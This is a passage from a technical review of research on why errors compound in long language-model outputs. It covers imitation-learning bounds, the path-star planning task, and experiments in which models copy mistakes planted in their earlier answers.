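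The quadratic bound multiplies the error rate per step, e, by T twice, once for the chance of a mistake and once for its cost. Foster and colleagues also assume that a single mistake can lose the entire reward, but they bound the chance of a mistake directly from the amount of data. If that chance stays constant as traces get longer, the rate of first errors per step must fall roughly in proportion to 1/T. This is possible because a longer trace gives the learner more examples of the same rule. LeCun's formula, by contrast, keeps e fixed as the length increases.

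So the result shows that mistakes can be rare enough for recovery not to matter, not that models recover from them. Foster and colleagues also proved that under these conditions no method that consults the expert interactively, including DAgger, can do better for every class of models, even when every mistake is easy to undo.

A person or a model could have continued most real reasoning traces in many ways, and the bound is weaker for such experts. When only the final answer counts, the loss still does not depend on T, but it shrinks as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many traces. When every step counts, the number of traces needed can grow with the square of T, even with an interactive expert.

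Other theorists have reached similar conclusions about chains of thought. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (2025) finds that the number of training examples needed is nearly independent of the chain's length if one rule generates every step, but must grow linearly with length if each step has its own rule. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) adds that the number also grows linearly in general when the learner sees only final answers. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) recounts one argument for why the number of wrong traces need not depend on length. Every wrong trace contains at least one wrong step, so a learner that makes at most 50 wrong predictions before mastering the rule gets at most 50 traces wrong, however long they are.

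Foster and colleagues tested their theory with imitators that had the same neural network architecture as their experts, so each imitator could represent its expert exactly. They varied the episode length from 50 to 500 steps in Walker2d, a simulated walking figure, and the Atari game BeamRider. As episodes got longer, the gap between imitator and expert hardly changed in Walker2d and narrowed in BeamRider, perhaps because longer episodes contain more data. It widened slightly in a game where a car dodges obstacles.

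The results were less favourable in the only language task, in which a small transformer had to complete strings of three kinds of brackets so that all of them closed in the right order. It earned 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. With the number of training strings fixed, the imitator fell further behind the expert as the strings got longer. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the more complex rule that longer strings require, and their measure of complexity, based on the size of the expert's weights, did rise with length. But complexity and errors both rose with length, so this cannot show that complexity rather than length caused the errors. A fair test would make the strings longer without making the rule harder. Chains of thought are probably more like the bracket task than the walking task, because later steps often depend on a growing number of earlier results.

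### When the student cannot match the teacher

The guarantee fails if the learner's model class does not include the expert. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) showed in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that next-token training may then select a model whose distance from the expert grows in proportion to the length of the text, even when a good model is available.

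An invented example shows how this can happen. An expert writes traces of 1,000 tokens with one right token at each position, and training selects whichever of two models has the lower log loss. Model A copies the expert perfectly except on one problem in 1,000, where it gives the right token and a wrong token a 50% probability each at every position. Model B gives the right token a 99.94% probability at every position on every problem. The average log loss per trace is 0.001 × 1,000 × ln 2, or 0.69, for A and about 0.60 for B, so training selects B.

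| Length of trace | Flawless traces, model A | Flawless traces, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 99.9% | 94% |
| 1,000 tokens | 99.9% | 55% |
| 10,000 tokens | 99.9% | 0.2% |

B has the lower training loss at all three lengths because log loss penalizes a model heavily for doing very badly on a few problems and only lightly for being slightly unreliable on all of them.

Model B follows LeCun's curve exactly, even though it has no exposure bias. Rohatgi and colleagues treat error amplification and exposure bias as the same thing, but they measure how far whole traces differ from the expert's. The reason their result gives for compounding errors therefore need not involve the mismatch in prefixes.

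Rohatgi and colleagues also proved that growth in proportion to length is unavoidable for any method that fits one step after another, even with unlimited data. This result covers some interactive methods that train on the learner's own states, so training on self-written prefixes would not necessarily help. However, the proof uses a class of models with separate parameters at every step, unlike a transformer, and an expert whose squared distance from the best model is only 2^−T, which stays close to zero even when multiplied by T. The choice between models A and B doesn't depend on either condition. A method that compares whole traces can avoid the growth in principle, but they consider it computationally impractical.

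When a small student imitates a large teacher, the expert is within reach if some setting of the student's parameters matches the teacher's next-token probabilities after every prefix in the teacher's traces. Suppose the teacher writes "17 × 24 = 408" without any working. A student that can multiply only by one digit at a time will not reliably produce 408, however many such traces it trains on. It might still solve the problem by first writing the partial products 340 and 68. The student could therefore learn to solve these problems well even though it cannot match the teacher's next-token probabilities.

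Rohatgi and colleagues say this may occur when a powerful teacher is distilled into a weaker student. It would fit Luo and colleagues' finding that the smallest models never regained their original accuracy, even after training on 220,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1. It also complicates comparisons between training on the teacher's traces and training on the student's own. The student's traces contain only steps it can take, so switching to them removes the unreachable steps as well as the mismatch in prefixes.

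Training on the student's own mistakes may also help for reasons unrelated to length. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the expert's first step is very hard to imitate, but any mistake is easy to correct in the second. A learner trained only on recordings of the expert needs a great many of them, while one trained with DAgger can learn the correction without learning to imitate the first step.

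A weak student does not always do much worse on its own text, though. In one test, He and colleagues trained a 4-layer student on the output of their 16-layer teacher. The student was much weaker, with a perplexity of 84 on Wikipedia text against the teacher's 24. Yet its next-word probabilities were at most 3% further from the teacher's after its own text than after the teacher's text, and this gap did not grow as the text got longer.

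*Backtracking When It Strays* nevertheless derives quadratic growth for distillation. It assumes that the student differs from the teacher by at most ε per step on the teacher's prefixes, and concludes that the distance between their full traces of T steps can grow as T²ε. The same assumption gives a tighter bound, because the probability that the two models diverge anywhere in T steps is at most Tε. The derivation also keeps ε fixed as traces get longer, but Foster and colleagues showed that ε need not stay fixed when the student can match the teacher.

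### Traces longer than the training traces

*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* and the analysis by Foster and colleagues both assume that traces have the same length in training and in use. Takanami and Pehlevan dropped this assumption. They trained a model on short runs of gradient descent for linear regression problems. Gradient descent improves an estimate in small steps, and the model learned to compute each estimate from the one before. It then continued on its own for more steps than it had seen in training.

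The outcome depends on α, the number of data points in each problem divided by the number of unknowns, and φ, which measures the total supply of training steps relative to the number of unknowns. If φ is greater than both 1 and 1/α, the model learns the exact rule and stays accurate far beyond the training length. If each problem has half as many data points as unknowns, for example, φ must be greater than 2. Every training prefix came from the teacher, so teacher forcing was enough in this setting.

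With too little training, the model adds a similar small error at every step, so errors accumulate. If α is below 1, the model goes through three more stages as training continues. First, errors amplify, with each step multiplying the existing error. At this stage, the model has learned to use its current estimate but not yet how to use it correctly. Then the error stays bounded, and finally the model learns the exact rule.

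Amplification is closer than accumulation to what exposure bias predicts, because existing errors make later ones larger. In this theory, training on more of the teacher's steps eliminated it. The pattern loosely resembles the decline and recovery in Luo and colleagues' experiments, but the theory's model receives only its current estimate as input, whereas a reasoning model's input still includes all its earlier mistakes. When Takanami and Pehlevan trained small attention models with fewer restrictions, more training again made long runs worse before it made them better. For the more realistic type, though, the boundary between accumulation and amplification was blurred.

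### Errors in a minority of tokens

Long texts might also survive because most of their tokens are easy. *Beyond Exponential Decay* divides the n tokens of a text into k key tokens, which depend on distant context, and the rest, which grammar and nearby words largely determine. The chance of a correct text is then about

(1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where e_key and e_non are the error rates for the two kinds of token. Suppose a text has 10,000 tokens. If every token has an error rate of 0.1%, about 0.005% of such texts are free of errors. If only 9% of the tokens have that error rate and the others are never wrong, the figure is 41%.

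The paper takes the 9% from an earlier study of natural text. It also suggests that k grows more slowly than n, or stops growing, in which case accuracy would fall much more slowly than LeCun's formula implies, or level off. The 9% does not support this, because if key tokens make up a constant share of the text, k grows in proportion to n and accuracy still decays exponentially, only more slowly. At 100,000 tokens, the 41% becomes about 0.01%. The paper acknowledges that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

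It also cites majority voting, in which a model answers a question several times and the most common answer is chosen. Voting raised accuracy by 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the paper presents this as incompatible with a uniform error rate. But voting would work with a uniform rate too. If 37% of traces reach the right answer and the others are spread over many wrong ones, the right answer is still the most common.

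The number of key tokens in reasoning probably varies by task. A long explanation may depend on a few decisions, while a sum of 100 numbers has 100 intermediate results that must all be right. In either case, separating key tokens from the rest helps describe how often errors occur, but doesn't show whether one error makes the next more likely. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay*, the text after a key error tends to stay consistent with it, which is error propagation.

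### Which assumptions reasoning models meet

Reasoning models usually satisfy two of Foster and colleagues' conditions. A benchmark that grades only the final answer keeps the total reward at 1 or less, and a transformer uses the same parameters at every position. Another condition is that the model can represent the expert's policy, which depends on where the training traces came from. A model trained on its own successful attempts comes close to meeting this condition, but a one-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces probably does not.

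The theory helps explain how errors depend on length, but developers cannot use it to work out how many traces they need. A model with a billion 16-bit parameters has so many possible settings that ln M is about 11 billion. With 100,000 traces, the bound is far above the highest possible reward, so it guarantees nothing. Foster and colleagues expect that behaviour cloning is often unstable in practice and that current theory is too coarse to explain why.

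The bound also requires the problems in use to come from the same distribution as the training problems. A reasoning model often writes a longer trace when a problem is harder than any it was trained on, so this condition and the one about length tend to fail together. Exposure bias is therefore a more plausible cause of errors on unusually hard problems, and in small models distilled from much stronger ones, than in a large model working on familiar problems at familiar lengths.

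## The case that teacher forcing teaches the wrong thing to begin with

The quadratic bound and the replies to it both assume that teacher forcing produces a model that predicts reference text well. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) dispute this in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. They argue that on some tasks, teacher forcing lets a model predict most of an answer without learning how to solve the problem. The model then goes wrong at the first hard step, before its own output contains any errors that could cause later ones.

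### The path-star task

Their example is a puzzle about a graph in which several arms leave a central node. The model receives the connections in random order, the central node and a goal at the end of one arm. It must write out the arm that leads to the goal. A small version looks like this:

3→20, 7→5, 12→3, 18→9, 7→12, 5→18. Start: 7. Goal: 9.

The answer is 7, 5, 18, 9. Only the step after 7 involves a choice, between 5 and 12. Working back from the goal settles it, because 9 comes after 18 and 18 comes after 5.

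Under teacher forcing, the model learns to predict 18 from a prefix that already contains the 5, so it only has to find the connection that starts with 5 and copy its other end. It can get from 18 to 9 in the same way, so it can learn both predictions without learning how to tell from the goal that 5 was the right choice. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

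Once the model has learned to copy, only predicting the first node can still teach it to look ahead, and partial progress doesn't improve that prediction. If any backward lookup is wrong, the model ends up at an arbitrary node, even if the others are right. With ten candidate operations for each of four lookups, only one of the 10,000 combinations works. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) relates the problem to parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones, where knowing all but one of the digits doesn't help.

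Bachmann and Nagarajan trained two transformers and Mamba, a model with a different architecture, on 200,000 such graphs. The test graphs had the same number and length of arms as the training graphs, but different node numbers. They also tried two other kinds of training. In teacherless training, a dummy token replaces every answer node in the prefix, so the model must predict the whole arm from the question alone. In reversed training, the model still learns by ordinary teacher forcing, but it writes the arm from the goal back to the centre, so every step is a single lookup. The table shows the share of test graphs that the largest model, GPT-2 Large, solved.

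| Arms | Nodes per arm, with centre | Teacher forcing | Teacherless | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 20 | 49.2% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 5 | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5% | 0% | 99.9% |

With teacher forcing, the model did no better than picking an arm at random. Reversed training shows that the individual lookups are easy to learn. Where teacherless training succeeded, it showed that the network can work out a whole arm before writing the first node. The network also learned the last nodes first, as it would if it were working back from the goal. But teacherless training is fragile. Where it scored zero, the model usually could not fit even the training examples, and the two smaller models solved only one of the graph types between them.

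The same difficulty arises in ordinary arithmetic, because the first digit of 340 + 68 depends on a carry from the digits after it. On three-digit addition, teacherless training needed fewer examples than standard training, though slightly more than training on sums written backwards.

### An error without a mismatch

This failure is not exposure bias, because the first node comes straight after the question, before the model has written anything, in both training and use. Frydenlund (2024) reproduced the failure in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*. The model still chose at random when the reference nodes were kept in the prefix during testing as well.

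The later steps were also no less accurate after an unexpected prefix. When Bachmann and Nagarajan put a randomly chosen first node in the prefix, the models followed that arm correctly to its end in at least 96% of cases, except on the 20-arm graphs, which they had trouble fitting. Given the right first node, a small transformer made very few mistakes even on arms of 40 nodes. With two arms, accuracy under teacher forcing was therefore about 49% whether the arms had 5 nodes or 20.

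*Looking beyond the next token* (Thankaraj, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless lists exposure bias among the problems this task reveals, because a wrong first node leads to a cascade of wrong ones. But each later node is correct given the one before it, so the cascade is error propagation. A defender of the exposure bias explanation could still point out that the model stops at the end of the wrong arm. No training answer contained a wrong arm or a way back from one, so the model had no chance to learn recovery.

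As in the multiplication example, a reference prefix reveals the hard part. Suppose there are two arms and the grader compares each node with the reference arm. A model that copies perfectly then scores about 100% on the later nodes after a reference prefix, but about 50% after its own prefix.

A path-star graph contains only one hard choice, so a model's errors on it cannot compound with length. But a long solution may contain many hard choices, and a model that guessed between two options at each of ten would get them all right in only about 0.1% of attempts, even with no exposure bias.

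### Is the shortcut to blame?

If copying prevented the model from learning the first node, removing the rest of the answer should help. Frydenlund trained models to predict the first node alone, and all 11 runs failed for every number of arms from two to five. So copying interferes with learning the first node only indirectly. Once the model can predict the later nodes by copying, they no longer provide a training signal that might have guided it to the right method. Bachmann and Nagarajan accept this version of the claim.

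Frydenlund found several reasons why the first node is so hard to learn alone, including the random order of the connections, overfitting, and a design in which each token can draw only on earlier ones. Every run succeeded when the connections of each arm stayed together and the question came before the graph. But this arrangement makes the task much easier, because the model can find the first node by counting back a fixed number of positions from the goal. With the connections fully shuffled, standard left-to-right models still failed. An encoder-decoder model, which can read the whole question in both directions, learned the task by teacher forcing in up to 5 of 11 runs when the training batches also showed the same graphs with different goals.

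A year later, Frydenlund (2025) got standard left-to-right models to learn the shuffled version too, in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*. Several small changes worked, at least on small graphs:

- hiding some answer nodes in the training prefix or replacing them with random ones;
- mixing arms of different lengths;
- naming any node on the arm as the goal, not just the last one;
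- training on certain branching trees and testing on path-star graphs.

Some of these changes leave the copying shortcut available. Frydenlund's explanation is that all the changes give the model easier versions of the same problem, from which it can learn the full method. In one such version, the goal is only two steps from the centre. The original task has no such intermediate problems.

Random replacement resembles scheduled sampling, but here it helped with a failure unrelated to prefixes the model generated itself. This supports Schmidt's doubt that such methods work by reducing exposure bias.

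None of Frydenlund's methods worked reliably as the graph's arms became longer or more numerous. But Frydenlund argues that the failure is unlikely to be as serious in complex tasks, because minor changes remove it so easily. Bachmann and Nagarajan had conjectured that the failure would also affect tasks such as writing stories with planned plot twists, but they did not test this.

Other work suggests that training models to predict only the next token matters more than training them on reference prefixes. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict several future tokens at once, still from reference prefixes. On graphs with two arms of five nodes, predicting two tokens instead of one raised accuracy from 50% to 100%. More data did not help the one-token model. In a second task, every node on the path branched,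 so copying could not reveal the next step. The one-token model improved with more data on this task, which supports Bachmann and Nagarajan's view of the shortcut, but it usually still did worse than the others. Multi-token training also raised accuracy on 3-SAT, a logic puzzle, from 10% to as much as 87%, but on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, only from 60% to 65%.

Predicting further ahead isn't always enough. In *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025), models that predicted four tokens at once failed on graphs with five arms of length five. A model that also learned to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they would appear solved every test graph. In *On the Trainability of Masked Diffusion Language Models via Blockwise Locality* (2026), masked diffusion models, which can fill in an answer in any order, reached near-perfect accuracy on graphs of this size.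 The useful training signal came from working backwards.

Ordinary next-token training can also succeed if the model has memorised the graph. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) trained models on the individual connections of one fixed graph of up to 50,000 nodes, and on naming the first node for three quarters of its arms. The models then named the first node on the remaining arms with up to 100% accuracy. They had learned similar internal representations for nodes on the same arm, which reduced a search of many steps to a single comparison. But in reasoning problems, the particular facts are usually in the question, as they are in the version of the task that models fail.

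### What a chain of thought changes

The path-star answer leaves out the reasoning that produces it, but a trace could include that reasoning: "9 comes after 18, 18 comes after 5, and 5 comes after 7, so the path is 7, 5, 18, 9." Each step is then a single lookup, which teacher forcing can teach, as the reversed answers showed. Bachmann and Nagarajan say that their result does not contradict the success of chain-of-thought training, because their task requires the model to do the hidden reasoning before it writes the first token.

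Thankaraj and colleagues tested a partial version of this. They kept teacher forcing but changed some of the training answers, inserting one or more later nodes before the first choice. In the small example, 18 would appear before the model had to choose 5. On graphs with arms of five nodes, accuracy rose to 100%, from 50% with two arms, 20% with five arms and 5% with twenty. The models did not need to write the inserted nodes when tested on these graphs, but they did on graphs with two arms of ten nodes, where the best version scored 50% when it answered directly and 91% when it wrote some later nodes first.

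Two results suggest that a trace can be too concise to learn from. Frydenlund also trained models to list the first and last node of each arm before answering, but only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. The models could find and sort the nodes at one end of the arms, but could not match them with those at the other, because the list skipped the steps in between. *On the Bias of Next-Token Predictors Toward Systematically Inefficient Reasoning* (2025) found that small models learning to find the shortest path through a graph were more confident in their next tokens after training on inefficient traces than on efficient ones.

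The mechanism should therefore matter most for polished solutions, which often state a choice before the reason for it. A proof in analysis may begin "let δ = ε/3", and the reader learns why only when three error terms appear at the end. A model trained on such proofs can learn to check the final sum using the earlier lines, but it gets little help in choosing the 3. The mechanism should matter less for traces that record false starts and calculations.

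Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined traces with backtracking in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* They added a separate start node before the centre of a five-arm graph and trained a transformer on walks that, at each step, had a 70% chance of moving towards the goal and a 30% chance of jumping back to the start. These walks never show how to choose an arm. A model that cannot tell the arms apart splits the 70% equally, giving each arm 14%, so jumping back becomes the most probable single move. When the model always took its most probable move, it often went back and forth between the start and the centre, and it solved only 5% of the graphs. Sampling moves from its predicted probabilities raised accuracy only to about the 20% expected by chance.

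Pipis and colleagues found signs of the same problem in real reasoning models. On competition mathematics, OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck repeating itself in 30% of its answers when it always chose the most probable token, compared with 4% for its teacher, QwQ-32B. In one case, they gave the teacher the student's text from just before the repetition began, and the teacher made substantial progress. It was therefore still possible to make progress from that text, and the student may not have learned the next step. But they did not test whether the student could have taken that step after a prefix written by the teacher, so exposure bias may also have contributed.

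In another experiment, the training walks chose an arm at random, followed it to the end, and returned to the start if it was the wrong one. This strategy requires no lookahead, since the model only has to recognise the goal when it gets there. Trained on these walks with teacher forcing alone, the model solved about 99% of the graphs when its choices included some randomness. Its walks averaged about 30 nodes, compared with six for the direct path. Most of the extra nodes were on wrong arms, and a grader could easily mistake them for compounding errors.

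## The case that models copy their own mistakes

Exposure bias and the path-star failure both occur because the model has failed to learn something. But a model could predict its training text very well and still compound errors, because text that contains one mistake is more likely to contain others. A pupil who gets the first sum on a worksheet wrong is more likely than the rest of the class to get the second one wrong, and a model trained on many worksheets can learn this pattern. If the model later makes a mistake, that mistake becomes part of the prefix and raises the probability of another.

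### Accurate predictions of flawed text

Suppose 90% of the training texts come from careful writers, who get 1% of their steps wrong, and 10% come from careless writers, who get 20% wrong. A perfect predictor of these texts has to infer from the prefix which kind of writer probably wrote it.

| Prefix so far | Chance that the writer is careless | Chance that the next step is wrong |
|---|---|---|
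| Nothing | 10% | 2.9% |
| One correct step | 8% | 2.6% |
| One wrong step | 69% | 14% |
| Two wrong steps | 98% | 20% |

These predictions are exactly right for the training texts, and every prefix is familiar. Even so, an error is more than five times as likely after a wrong step as after a correct one.

In this example, copying makes errors cluster but doesn't make them more frequent. If the predictor samples each step from its own probabilities, it reproduces the mix of texts it learned from, so the error rate is 2.9% at step 100, the same as at step 1. About 33% of 100-step runs contain no error, compared with 5% if errors occurred independently at the same rate.

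The average error rate can rise if the model also makes slips that the writers would not have made, for example because it is worse at arithmetic. It then continues as if a careless writer had made the slip. *Shaking the foundations* (2021), a theoretical paper on models that choose actions by predicting them, calls this a delusion because the model treats its own actions as evidence about the task. The paper finds that the problem arises only when a hidden factor, here the writer's skill, affects both the actions and what follows.

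*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen et al., 2021) found signs of copying in Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. The researchers put three solved examples before each of 158 programming problems, with solutions that were either correct or contained a subtle bug, such as a count that was off by one. Codex wrote buggy code more often after the buggy examples, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) notes that larger models still wrote more correct code overall. It attributes the growing gap to better imitation, since buggy code in the training data probably tends to precede more buggy code.

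Two years later, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, described a similar effect in factual answers. They wrote questions to which ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer first and then an explanation with at least one false claim. When asked separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 87%, so the models usually supported their wrong answers with claims they could identify as false. These models answered before explaining, whereas a reasoning model reasons before answering, though it can also commit to a wrong result early in its trace.

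*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) measured how strongly such errors cluster in long factual answers by Qwen3 models. In the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, an unsupported claim was 1.08 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the ratio was 1.71. Part of this increase is arithmetic, because the smallest model made an unsupported claim 74% of the time even after a supported one, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.35. But the gap also grew in percentage points, from about 6 to about 21. Chakrabarti counted only answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, to limit the influence of difficult topics. However, neighbouring claims often concern the same obscure detail, so one error may still not have caused the next.

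### Editing the history

To test for causation, researchers have to change the earlier answers and leave everything else alone. Sinha and colleagues did this with a running-sum task. The prompt gave the value of every word and each turn named the word to add, so the model never had to recall a fact or decide what to do next. The model made almost no errors when looking up a value and adding two numbers were tested separately, but it began to make them when it had to do both while keeping a total.

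Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with running totals, a chosen share of which were wrong. Suppose that "alarm" is worth 88, "coach" −31 and "doubt" −64, so the correct totals are 88, 57 and −7. If the history shows 60 in place of 57, step accuracy counts −4 as the correct next answer, because 60 − 64 = −4. A drop in step accuracy therefore means that the model is making new mistakes.

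Accuracy at turn 100 was highest after a history without errors and fell steadily as the share of wrong totals rose. Larger models did better after the error-free history, and the largest ones that Sinha and colleagues tested without thinking, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100. Increasing model size had therefore largely removed the harm done by a context of this length. But these models also became less accurate as the share of wrong totals rose, and this effect was stronger in larger models.

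Sinha and colleagues compare this to in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. A history of wrong totals is, in effect, a long list of examples in which the answer does not match the sum. This comparison helps explain the result but also limits how far it applies. The researchers chose the errors, and a history in which half the totals are wrong gives the model a much clearer pattern to follow than one slip in a long, otherwise correct trace.

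Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, used a task in which errors cannot propagate. The model receives a string of DNA letters and replaces each with its partner, A with T and C with G, so no answer depends on an earlier one. The researchers either added errors to the model's answer so far or fixed existing ones, then had the model write the next letter again. Adding errors made the next letter more likely to be wrong, and this effect was larger than the improvement from fixing errors. Length had a separate effect, but 95% of it appeared within the first 67 or so letters.

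The DNA result could also occur if corrupted letters made the model lose its place in the input, without it copying any mistakes. The model has to keep its place to find the next letter to translate, and its recent output helps it do so. If this were the cause, the most recent letters should matter most, but the share of correct letters in the whole answer had about twice the effect of the share in the last ten.

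Outside such controlled tasks, copying is harder to identify. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many actions) and looked for cases that resembled self-conditioning. They estimated that these made up about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a simulated household. But some of these cases could be ordinary error propagation, because they include agents that misjudged their progress after an earlier error misled them.

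### A counter that stays wrong

In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) tested an even simpler kind of memory. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed a ledger one record at a time for up to 400 steps. For each record, it had to write a running count of the records, copy a code, flag the code if it had appeared before, add two numbers and copy a random token. Over 20 runs on each of two computers, the count was never wrong in 16,000 steps.

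Serval then added 10 to the counter once, after at least 100 steps, in the model's own earlier answer. In all 20 runs, the counter was still 10 too high when Serval checked it 16 to 20 steps later. In a second set of 20 runs, Serval put a line with the last correct count before every later record. The counter returned to the true value within two steps in all 20.

This shows that a wrong value persists, but not that it leads to new errors. If the true count is 101 and the history shows 111, a model that writes 112 next has counted correctly from a wrong start. By Sinha and colleagues' measure of step accuracy, that step is correct. Serval's instructions also called for a running count, so the model had little reason to question the previous value. The experiment does show that a mistake can last even when the model has the information to correct it. All the records were still in the prefix,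 but the model never recounted them.

The reminders also came from a program that knew the true count, which a model working alone does not have. One reminder was often not enough. In a harder version, Serval put irrelevant text before every record, and the counter went wrong in 15 of 20 runs of 200 steps. A single reminder after the first error had these results:

| Outcome | Runs |
|---|---|
| Correct until the end | 4 |
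| Correct for at least five steps, then wrong again | 4 |
| Correct only briefly | 1 |
| Never correct again | 5 |
| Too few steps left to tell | 1 |

The counter never failed when the reminder came before every record from the second one on. With neutral text of the same length instead, it failed in 19 of 20 runs.

These experiments depend on scoring each part of an answer separately. If a line counts as wrong whenever any part of it is wrong, one persistent counter error looks like hundreds of new errors. In the 400-step runs with irrelevant text, more than 5,000 of 8,000 lines on one computer had a wrong counter. With whole-line scoring, the model would appear to have collapsed, although its codes and sums were about as accurate as before.

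Serval's first scoring program had the opposite fault. It gave each line only one label and put counter errors first, so it missed wrong codes and sums once a run's counter had failed. When a list of earlier codes preceded each record, the program missed 38 of 43 such mistakes on one computer. The list therefore seemed to make the model better at codes and sums (p = 0.0002). When Serval scored the parts separately, the improvement disappeared (p = 0.71). A similar fault could hide self-conditioning, or make it seem present when it isn't, in any task whose steps have several parts.

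One part of the task, recognising repeated codes, did become less reliable with length. The rate of first errors rose from about 0.2% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it. It also rose in runs that had been error-free until then, which copying cannot explain, though that finding is based on only five errors on each computer. Some of the repeated codes had last appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier, and repeats that distant could occur only late in a run.

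### Removing old turns

If mistakes in the history cause new ones, deleting the history should reduce errors. Sinha and colleagues let Gemma3-12B see only its most recent turns, and the smaller they made this window, the longer the model kept the running sum correct. The method works here because each new total depends only on the previous total and one new word. Deleting old turns cannot repair a wrong total that is still in the window, and it would fail in a proof that relies on a definition from the first page.

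A smaller window also shortens the context, so this test doesn't show how much of the benefit came from removing mistakes. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a model's earlier output can make it less reliable even when that output is irrelevant to the current problem. If so, deleting correct work would help too. *LEAD* (2026), a paper on long puzzles, compared cutting old context with splitting the task into isolated steps and found that isolation was the main source of reliability.

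*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) gave each model call only the information needed for one step. But its system also corrected errors as it went and discarded outputs whose form suggested a mistake, so we cannot attribute its success to the missing history alone.

In ordinary conversations, models often benefit little from seeing their old answers. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, replaced earlier answers in real chat logs with one-sentence summaries and had four models, including GPT-5.2, continue the conversations. A judge model often rated the new answers at least as highly as those written with the full history. In one case, a user asked for code that used one plotting method and later asked for a different method. The model introduced a bug by copying a setting from its old answer that suited only the first method,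 but wrote correct code when it didn't have that answer. However, about 36% of the later requests were self-contained, which partly explains why deleting so much did little harm.

Asking a model to check its earlier work helps less than removing that work from its context. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their previous total at every turn, the Gemma3 models improved at first but then ran out of context because the checks took up so much space. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors in the checks.

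### What the result on thinking models proves

Sinha and colleagues also repeated the main experiment with Qwen3 models that had been trained with reinforcement learning and wrote a reasoning trace before each answer. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same no matter what share of the earlier answers was wrong, even when all were. They concluded that thinking fixes self-conditioning.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why these models did not copy their earlier mistakes. Reinforcement learning may have made the models less inclined to continue the pattern in their context. Or the set-up may have protected them by removing the trace of each turn before the next one began. The history then held only short answers, and the traces that the researchers inspected did not refer back to those answers, so the models may have ignored them and any errors they contained.

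The experiment therefore shows that wrong answers from earlier turns don't necessarily harm a model that works out each turn afresh. It does not test errors inside a single trace, where the model is still reasoning from a prefix that contains the wrong intermediate result. Testing that requires planting errors within the trace.

Another of their experiments came closer to this situation. They prompted Gemma3 models, which are not reasoning models, to think step by step. These models stopped writing out their working when the history did not contain any, so Sinha and colleagues had to leave the earlier traces in place. They used a program to generate traces with planted errors, and accuracy still fell as the share of errors rose. But the Gemma3 and Qwen3 experiments differed in the models, their training and the contents of the history, so comparing them cannot show whether reinforcement learning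 or the removal of traces protected Qwen3. The question matters in practice because, according to *Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (2026), the history of a long session with a reasoning model now contains more trace than answer, unless the system deletes the traces.

The paper's scores for leading models are indirect evidence about single traces. Sinha and colleagues gave each model many words in one turn and measured the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time.

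| Model (2025) | Steps in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

Without a reasoning trace, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six steps. If the error rate was constant, GPT-5's score implies about one unrepaired error in 10,000 steps. Its errors were therefore either very rare or usually repaired, but we can't tell which from the final sum. Newer models have since replaced all four. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, used a different task, which was to calculate MD5, a standard checksum, through 196 tool calls that depend on one another. They present the result as a reason for less pessimism about compounding and self-conditioning. However, they used repeated sampling and voting to make the arithmetic reliable, so the result does not measure what a single uncorrected trace can do.

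Reasoning models are susceptible to mistakes in their context. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gave 11 models one or two wrong solutions to a problem, told them to check each one, and asked for a new solution. The table shows accuracy on 13 problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each.

| Model | No earlier solution | One wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
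| Gemini 3 Pro | 94% | 90% |
| GPT-5 | 88% | 82% |
| Nemotron-32B | 78% | 62% |
| Qwen3-32B | 55% | 31% |
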